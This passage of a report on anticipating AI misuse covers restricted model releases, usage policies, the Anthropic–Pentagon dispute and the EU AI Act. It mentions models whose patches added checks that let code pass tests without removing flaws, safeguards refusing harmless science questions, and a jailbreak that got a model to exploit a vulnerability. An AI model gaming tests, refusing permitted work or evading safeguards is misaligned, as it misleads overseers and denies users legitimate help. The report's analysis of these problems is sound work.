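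Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of 0.6%, which is unfair to the maintainers because most of the findings had never reached them. Garrity's September figures allow a better comparison, with Anthropic's ledger by then listing 202 findings as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not fixed, a fix rate of about 9%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, which would roughly double the rate, and Garrity could not reconcile the two totals. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism is valid and part misreads the data, and notes that the ledger leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software.

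Claude also overrated the severity of many findings. Where both ratings were available, it rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Volunteers therefore have to spend time working out which of the reports marked urgent actually are.

### Fable 5 and its safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with additional safeguards. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* checked for risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

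Anthropic in fact changed its position faster than that. On 2 June it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the necessary safeguards. A week later it judged that its own safeguards were robust enough. It had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the work may already have been nearly finished on 2 June. Outsiders could not have told from the June announcements how near the work was to completion.

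Anthropic predicted that some users would find *jailbreaks*, ways of getting around the safeguards. Outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. Amazon researchers then found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody.

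Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the forecast about jailbreaks was right and the bypass itself did little damage. The announcement had not warned customers that they could lose access for nearly three weeks because of a minor jailbreak. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

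The restricted version never became public, and what began as a delay has become a lasting division between customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the November model, while the public gets Fable 5.2, again the same model with safeguards. In October, Anthropic also introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Restricting access to its strongest models may explain why Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with them by September, though careful attackers could also have avoided detection.

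### OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens the safeguards for vetted security professionals. In June 2026 it also announced Project Daybreak, whose partners aim to "Patch the Planet". That phrase implies a forecast that AI can help repair vulnerabilities as well as find them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, using ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws under the two companies' programmes for professionals. Few of either model's repairs were complete. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that let the code pass the tests without removing the cause of the flaw.

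The study chose difficult flaws, and newer models may do better. Companies have also had more success with their own code. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it thought this was faster largely because they did not depend on volunteers. Even a good patch still has to be accepted by someone who knows the software.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on vetting users. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which implies that it predicted the model could help attackers. Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests that this method has limits, because Mythos's hacking ability came from general skill with code. Moonshot's models are also strong in general. In the company's own benchmarks, the earlier Kimi K3 mostly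 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. As with Stable Diffusion, people who download the weights can also train the missing material back in.

### How long a head start lasts

A restricted release buys time only until someone offers a similar model without restrictions, so the gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough upper limit. Measurements of the gap vary:

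- In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at 6 to 7 months.
- For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

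The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

A lag of 6 to 7 months from 7 April would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. The full range of 4 to 10 months runs from August 2026 to February 2027. Events have been consistent with this estimate. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look, but it means slow updates are already dangerous.

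A restricted release may lengthen the gap a little, because rivals cannot get the model's answers to train their own models on. In June, though, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight progress had made the question irrelevant. Mosk's results suggest otherwise for large companies, which made good use of just a few months.

The expected six-month head start is much too short to review the open-source backlog. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months and had people review about 6,000 of them, or 1,000 a month. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the model found nothing new.

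### Publicity, lost benefits and concentrated access

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2, and some said the same of Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures it won't explain. His objection to the figures has some merit, because the ledger and the dashboard disagreed.

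The evidence on ability mostly favours Anthropic. Mosk cites a US government test in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. But that test measured the ability to build exploits, which is not quite what Schneier disputed. Restricting the release could also have been the right decision even if it brought Anthropic publicity.

Restrictions also burden ordinary users. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent refusals of harmless science questions among the complaints about Fable 5. Anthropic said the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If they intervened in 5%, and 1 session in 10,000 was a real attempt at misuse, at least 499 of every 500 interrupted sessions would have been harmless. Preventing a serious attack may justify these interruptions, but they mostly affect programmers and biologists doing their jobs.

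Restricting access also gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the first users. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held exploits for almost every well-known software project, and adds that thieves had a much stronger reason to steal the model. All the launch partners were based in the United States, and Mosk warns of a lasting difference in software security between countries. In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

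## Usage policies and licences: rules written before the uses were known

A developer that opens a model to the public can no longer choose each user, so it relies on rules about what users may do. Its staff have to write most of these rules before they see how the public uses the model. One can therefore read a usage policy as a list of predicted misuses, although lawyers may have added some that nobody expected.

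### What the policies ban

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 different bans. These bans are part of the terms of service or the model's licence, so they are legally binding, unlike the out-of-scope uses listed on a model card.

| Subject | Policies that explicitly ban it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
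| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Weapons | 7 |

More policies named misinformation than child abuse. Klyman thinks this may show that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. Developers also protected their own business: 22 policies barred customers from building competing services or training other models on the output, compared with 21 that named harm to children.

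Every policy also banned breaking the law. This makes the list look complete because it covers nearly any crime someone might commit with the model, but it doesn't tell the developer's engineers what to look for. Klyman adds that developers put less work into making models refuse uses that few policies ban, and says they lack the data to build good filters for self-harm, for example.

The lists differ more than one would expect from companies with similar products. Anthropic listed 69 of the 127 bans and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, listed 46. The two matched on fewer than 60% of the categories. If Anthropic had banned everything that Cohere did, they would have differed on only 23 categories and matched on 82%. Klyman counted two bans as the same only if the wording was nearly identical. This exaggerates the disagreement, but the companies evidently worried about somewhat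 different things.

Developers of open-weight models banned slightly more uses on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 compared with 20). One reason, Klyman suggests, is that they lose little by banning a use, because they often can't enforce the ban. If so, a ban in an open-weight model's licence is weak evidence that anyone expected the use.

A more recent comparison of five companies' terms, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), found that the policies of Google, xAI and DeepSeek were much shorter and broader than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI's terms were the only ones that did not mention bullying, humiliating or shaming people, which many Grok users were doing to strangers in January 2026.

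### What prompted the changes

OpenAI at first approved GPT-3 customers' plans case by case, so it could judge a use without having listed it in advance. That became impractical as the number of customers grew. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in November 2021, and in March 2023 it stopped reviewing applications before launch, saying that better automated monitoring made this possible. The only evidence for that reason is OpenAI's own statement, but it is consistent with the growth in demand after ChatGPT.

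OpenAI banned erotic uses after the AI Dungeon affair in 2021. This is a clear case of a new use leading to a new rule, since OpenAI and the game's developer had both seen the stories before OpenAI wrote the ban.

New customers seem to explain the best-known change. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line banning "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier, according to Klyman. It kept its ban on developing weapons. OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools, so it had at least one military customer before it changed the rule.

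Anthropic revised its usage policy in August 2025, adding bans on using AI agents for hacking and relaxing its ban on political content. It justified the new bans by citing misuse that its own investigators had found, which is better evidence than most policy changes have. It relaxed the political ban because users had complained that a rule written to stop propaganda also blocked a good deal of ordinary work, such as policy research and civic education.

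Anthropic loosened its rules for government customers in stages. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. By January 2026 the policy for the US military also permitted offensive hacking operations and some intelligence collection.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's policy for Llama 2, released in July 2023, banned military use. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its rules.

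Meta had predicted the use, but the ban gave it no way to discover or stop the work. The project became public because the researchers described it in a paper. The paper is weak evidence that soldiers used ChatBIT, but a military unit that did use it would have had no reason to publish anything.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta said it would let US agencies and contractors use Llama for national security work. The report probably did not cause this decision, because Meta named many defence and technology firms as partners, and such arrangements take longer than three days. Meta had moved from banning military use altogether to banning it for only some armed forces. The narrower ban is even harder to enforce once the weights are public, because the model works equally well for all of them.

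### Licences that restrict use

*Responsible AI licences* (RAIL) let a developer publish a model but forbid certain uses of it. Anyone who passes on the model, or an adapted version, must include the same restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea to 2018 and reports that RAIL licences covered 1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 24% in January 2024, when 41,700 models had one. Well-known models such as Stable Diffusion drove much of the growth. Many people who adapted those models had to keep the licence, so the count is a poor measure of how many developers chose restrictions for themselves.

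The share of models with RAIL licences later fell to 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences, according to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*. If the 12.1% is a share of the nearly 650,000 models with a licence, the number of RAIL models had still almost doubled, to about 79,000. Some developers have also dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

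The same team ran a website where developers could build a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. People created 308 licences in about 14 months. They were least likely to choose clauses about death and bodily harm. The team thinks this is probably because it is hard to imagine how a text generator would lead to either. The self-harm cases that Mengesha and colleagues counted show one way it can happen.

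As of 2025, no court had tested these restrictions, according to McDuff and colleagues, who call the tools for checking whether people obey them "severely lacking". Klyman describes two legal doubts. RAIL licences rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Even if it does, the original developer may be unable to sue someone who got the model from another user. Scammers are unlikely to read the licence, but the restrictions may still influence companies, whose lawyers prefer to avoid the risk. Klyman expects most private firms to comply.

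### Can a rule cover a use nobody foresaw?

A developer that publishes a model under an ordinary open-source licence cannot later withdraw its permission. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of WizardLM 2, which Microsoft deleted soon after release because it had not tested the model for toxic output. By then people had downloaded and reshared the model, and they kept their rights to use it.

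Developers can try to cover unforeseen uses by writing broad rules. Llama 2's policy forbade activities that risk death or injury, including any use related to operating "heavy machinery", a term it did not define. This could stop a dangerous use that nobody at Meta had imagined. Klyman notes that it could also apply to a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into commands. Someone must later decide whether a broad ban covers a particular use, and with an open-weight model nobody may be in a position to do so.

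Gagnon and colleagues propose instead that developers reserve the right to change the rules. In their example, a developer publishes a model that analyses how people move, to prevent accidents at work, and then learns that someone is using it for mass surveillance. Under a "modifiable" licence, the developer could ban surveillance or withdraw the model, and give users 30 days to comply. To prevent abuse, the new terms would have to apply to everyone, and developers could not use them to punish a rival or start charging a fee.

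Updatable rules answer the objection that nobody can list every use at release, but the developer must still learn about the new use and then reach the people responsible. Gagnon and colleagues admit that a notice in the licence files would probably not reach every copy. Updatable rules also make the model riskier to build on, because a company could lose the right to use part of its product at a month's notice. They work much better for an API, where the developer can change the terms for all its customers and close the accounts of those who refuse.

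### What a developer can enforce

Developers can block answers and ban accounts through an API, but it is harder to establish how consistently they do so. Of the 14 developers whose reports Klyman cites, 10 disclosed some details of enforcement and only 8 said whether users could appeal. Google had taken no action under its policy for generative AI.

Strict enforcement has drawbacks too. A ban on discussing illegal drugs can hinder a charity that gives safety advice to people who use them, and safety researchers risk losing their accounts for testing whether a model breaks the rules. Cloud companies that sell access to several developers' models would need separate checks for each developer's rules, and Klyman found little evidence that they had built them.

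The penalties for misusing an open-weight model have little practical effect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares several. Breaking the rules for Llama 4 ends the user's licence, and Google's terms for its Gemma models let it restrict use, but neither penalty deletes copies that users have already downloaded. Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models provides for warnings and removal, but the model cards do not mention the policy, so someone who downloads the weights may never see it.

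### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Between September 2025 and late 2026, a dispute with the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, tested whether Anthropic could hold a powerful customer to limits set in advance. Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But according to the largely undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the department used Claude. So although Anthropic had kept the model's weights private, it did not have the control that an API normally provides.

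In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is the kind of warning found in model cards about out-of-scope uses. Its main worry about surveillance was that AI made possible new forms of it that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing laws, so a promise to obey those laws would not be enough.

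The government argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a product within the law. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a "veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that it creates uncertainty for military operations when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable, since nobody wants a contract dispute during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

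When Anthropic refused to give way, the government ended the contract and took wider action against the company. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Hegseth's department also barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

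The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after the military installed it, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The government was left only with its statement that it could not trust the company. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

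On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade body that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave both words their neutral meanings, so the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop hostile actors who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. If she is right, Anthropic would have been less exposed to the designation if it had never intended to enforce its restrictions.

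Judge Gregory Katsas, one of the majority, had also raised a more general worry at the hearing in May, saying that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true, but it is equally true of a language model from a supplier that accepts all lawful uses.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

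## Impact assessments and the legal duty to foresee misuse

Unlike a usage policy, which sets rules for other people, an impact assessment requires the developer, or the organisation that uses the system, to study how the system could hurt people and decide what to do about it. Some governments now require these assessments by law, and the EU's rules expressly cover misuse. There is little evidence to work from before release, but waiting until afterwards may be too late to prevent harm.

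### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that while a technology is new and easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

The argument rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, according to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010). For AI models, whether the assumption about power holds depends on how the model is released. OpenAI was able to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on the company's own computers. Stability AI could not have withdrawn Stable Diffusion once people had downloaded it.

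Genus and Stirling list several of Collingridge's remedies for the dilemma, including keeping other options open and choosing technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes. They add that experience with a class of similar technologies may be enough to avoid "big mistakes" with a new one. Before Stable Diffusion existed, for example, deepfake forums had shown what some people would do with it.

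General-purpose models make the dilemma worse because an assessor needs to know what a system is for. For a mugshot search tool, the assessor can ask whose photographs are in the collection and how an officer will check a match. There is no comparable list of questions for a language model, since the same product helps pupils with homework and helped a Russian propagandist write employment contracts. Waiting to see how people use a model does not solve the problem either, because uses can change, as ChatGPT's did within a year.

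### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar only after the worst harm had happened. In August 2017 the army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, conducted the assessment from May to September 2018. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept control of the contents.

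BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) found that a minority of users in Myanmar were trying to use Facebook to undermine democracy and incite violence offline. The company had about 20 million users in the country but no staff there. BSR recommended stricter action against false posts that could lead to violence, a team that understood the country, and similar assessments in other high-risk markets. It also suggested preserving deleted posts as evidence. None of its key recommendations was for Facebook to change how it ranked posts, although the company had begun rewarding comments and reshares that January. The closest recommendation was to research how hate speech spread and act on the findings.

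Facebook published the study on 5 November 2018. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that it had not done enough before that year. Facebook had since hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech, 63% of which it had found itself. In the last quarter of 2017, in the months after the army's campaign began, it had found 13% itself and depended on other people to point out the rest.

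It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the assessment. Facebook had announced its hiring target before BSR finished, and BSR noted that some of its recommendations built on work already under way. Facebook banned the army chief in August, when UN investigators released their preliminary report.

*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects that BSR barely examined Facebook's part in the atrocities. Under UN principles, companies should "identify and assess" their effects on human rights, while BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them. BSR explained in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* that it had chosen to look forward rather than repeat what others had documented. It was reasonable to leave that documentation to the UN, but BSR did not investigate which warnings Facebook had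 received and why it had not acted on them, which Facebook needed to know to do better in the next country.

### What the EU AI Act means by foreseeable

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some foresight. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it at work. Article 3 defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends for the system, and counts "promotional or sales materials and statements" as evidence of it. A company therefore cannot advertise a use and then disclaim it in the manual. Under this definition, Amazon's 2016 suggestion that customers use Rekognition to look for people "of interest or concern" would have helped to set the system's intended purpose.

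*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The definition covers misuse with or without bad intent, such as a stalker identifying strangers with a face search tool, or a school ranking pupils with software made to rank job applicants. It does not cover someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot designed to give advice, because that person is using the product as intended.

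The European Commission's text of *Article 9* sets out what providers of *high-risk* systems must do. These include systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI safety components in some regulated products. The provider has to:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use
- estimate and evaluate the risks of both the intended use and foreseeable misuse
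- evaluate further risks that appear in data collected after the sale
- adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step

The last step refers only to risks of the intended use, so a provider could argue that it has to study misuse but not prevent it. A later paragraph makes that reading doubtful, because it calls for reducing all the risks "identified and evaluated" in the process, as far as is technically feasible. The duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

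The Act requires more precision than most model cards contain. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and requires tests against thresholds set in advance. But it doesn't set a number for "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider might call a misuse remote if only 1 user in 10,000 would attempt it, even if the product has millions of users.

A statement about out-of-scope use can also protect a provider from a legal duty. If another company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should make that change. Such a statement, like many bans in usage policies, is therefore weak evidence that the provider predicted the use.

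### General-purpose models

For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act bases providers' duties on systemic risk instead of an intended purpose. Article 55 requires providers to test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, release or use. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

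A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or the harm they could do to the public. A developer can therefore examine a few grave dangers without listing every use, but it can also ignore common misuse. Fake product reviews, for example, are hardly specific to advanced models, since GPT-2 could write them in 2019.

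A code of practice published in 2025 gives more detail, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company following the safety chapter must complete a full risk process before it releases such a model in the EU or significantly updates one. The company identifies possible systemic risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and repeats its safeguards and analysis until every risk is acceptable. *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the chapter also requires monitoring throughout the model's life.

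This procedure might have delayed the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but only if OpenAI had considered the update significant and flattery a systemic risk. Requiring developers to assess risks does not help much with harms they fail to identify.

### The dates after the changes of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

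| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

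A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A change in how a system is used does not end the exemption, so an employer could start relying much more heavily on an old hiring tool without bringing it under the new rules.

The postponement also affects deployers. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price some kinds of insurance, will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. This is a sensible way to deal with the missing purpose, because a bank knows what it wants a model to do even if the developer doesn't. Under the 2026 changes, deployers can reuse parts of their data protection assessments and are due to receive a questionnaire, possibly with an automated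 tool. That will save time, but it may encourage them to fill in the questionnaire without thinking much about the system.

The new ban on sexual images uses foreseeability as a direct test of legality. For systems not intended to make such images, the ban applies if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. Authorities judging the safeguards must consider foreseeable attempts to get around them and how the provider released the system. The provider must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

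For images of adults, however, the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The European Union expressly excluded partial nudity that does not reveal those parts. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok users made of women in January 2026 would therefore fall outside the ban, even though the women had not consented to them.

### Monitoring after the sale

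*Article 72* of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data, which may come from deployers or other sources, on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. It was originally supposed to adopt a binding template, but the 2026 changes replaced this with a voluntary one.

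Providers do not have to collect sensitive operational data from police forces and other law enforcement agencies, which is reasonable because such data could expose an investigation. But a provider that cannot see how officers use its system may keep predicting careful use. Amazon, for example, recommended a high confidence threshold for police searches, but the sheriff's office in Oregon said it used no threshold at all.

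### Yearly reports from large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the systemic risks of their services, including those from their design and recommender systems, act to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. They must also assess these risks before introducing a function likely to have a critical effect on them.

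A platform can assess its risks every year and still miss a major one, as X did with Grok, which its reports never mentioned. This omission matters more since the 2026 changes because the EU now treats these reports as the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into a large platform, and a regulator who started with X's would have found nothing about Grok. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

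The Commission's investigation of X may also settle what happens when a platform skips an assessment. If the Commission finds that X should have submitted one before adding Grok's functions, it could penalize X for that omission alone, whether or not the assessment would have been accurate.

### Product liability and the published list of risks

Courts also consider foresight, usually after somebody has been hurt. Under product liability law, a maker can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if the user used it in a way the instructions advised against. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though its maker intended it for sitting. In many American states, a claimant can argue that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, or that the maker failed to warn users adequately.

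The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. A maker has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence depends on the knowledge available in the field, so a company does not gain it merely by failing to look.

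A developer's published list of risks can help either side in a lawsuit. If a system card warns that a chatbot may encourage delusions, and a user is later harmed in that way, the claimant can quote the card to show that the company knew of the risk. The company can quote it to show that it tested for the problem and gave a warning, but this is less convincing if the warning was in a long technical document that ordinary users never open.

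The law thus gives developers two conflicting incentives. A general warning about almost everything may help in a later dispute, so developers have a reason to write long lists with low precision. They also have a reason to avoid specific internal forecasts, because an estimate that 2,000 teenagers a month will ask a chatbot about self-harm, for example, could be very damaging if the company then did little. Instagram's lawyers have already removed data from a presentation on teen safety because of the risk of litigation. Courts could make companies less reluctant to produce such forecasts by giving them credit for investigating a danger and acting on what they found.

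### Do assessments predict what happens?

Canada has one of the oldest compulsory schemes for government AI. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using software to make or support many decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score puts the system on one of four levels. At the higher levels, a person must make the final decision, so the assessment has a definite consequence, unlike a warning on a model card. But departments assess their own projects, and the score measures how serious the effects might be, not whether they later occurred.

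No published evaluation appears to have scored the predictions in Canada's assessments or the EU platform reports against later outcomes. The same seems true of exercises in which people affected by a system imagine how it could change their lives. These exercises may well produce a wider range of harms than a developer would alone, but a wider range is little evidence of accuracy. The researchers who studied NeurIPS impact statements and software for suggesting harms did not test accuracy either.

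A few of the Myanmar study's predictions can be checked informally against later events. BSR expected the state to increasingly police online communication, named a government block on Facebook as a possible harm, and advised the company to plan for the 2020 elections, which it considered a dangerous period. In February 2021 the army seized power, claiming fraud in those elections, and had Facebook blocked within days. BSR had anticipated that the government might block Facebook, but the army did so after overthrowing that government.

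This is a fairly good result, but it is one case, and BSR gave no probabilities. Recent arrests and vague new laws had also made the general direction of events easier to foresee. Many of the people BSR consulted in Myanmar probably knew this already, which is a strong practical reason to consult them. Facebook could have learned the same things from them before August 2017 if it had commissioned the study earlier.

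### Before release or from usage data?

Assessing a model before release lets the developer change it before anyone depends on it, and only an assessment at this stage can lead the developer not to release the model at all. The main drawback is delay, which keeps the model's benefits from users and achieves nothing if the predicted harm was never likely. Staff may also spend weeks documenting remote dangers while missing a common one. The burden is greatest for small companies, which have fewer people to spare.

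Repeated assessment uses evidence of what people do with a model, and OpenAI found medical spam and the growth of personal advice in its usage records. But the developer learns from harm that has already happened to the first victims. Monitoring also intrudes on people who aren't misusing the model. AI Dungeon's players were angry when they learnt that staff might read their private stories, and even automatic sorting requires a company to process intimate conversations.

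A harmful use can grow much larger between yearly reviews than between quarterly ones. If a use that doubles every two months starts just after a review, it will be 64 times as large (2⁶) by the next yearly review, but only about 2.8 times as large (2^1.5) by the next quarterly one. Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, so the entire surge could have fallen between monthly reviews. For such sudden problems, a developer needs automatic alerts and somebody with the authority to switch a feature off.

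An API developer can combine a short assessment before release with frequent reviews afterwards, because it has usage logs and can still change the product. A developer that publishes its weights has neither advantage, so it has much more reason to do a thorough assessment before release.
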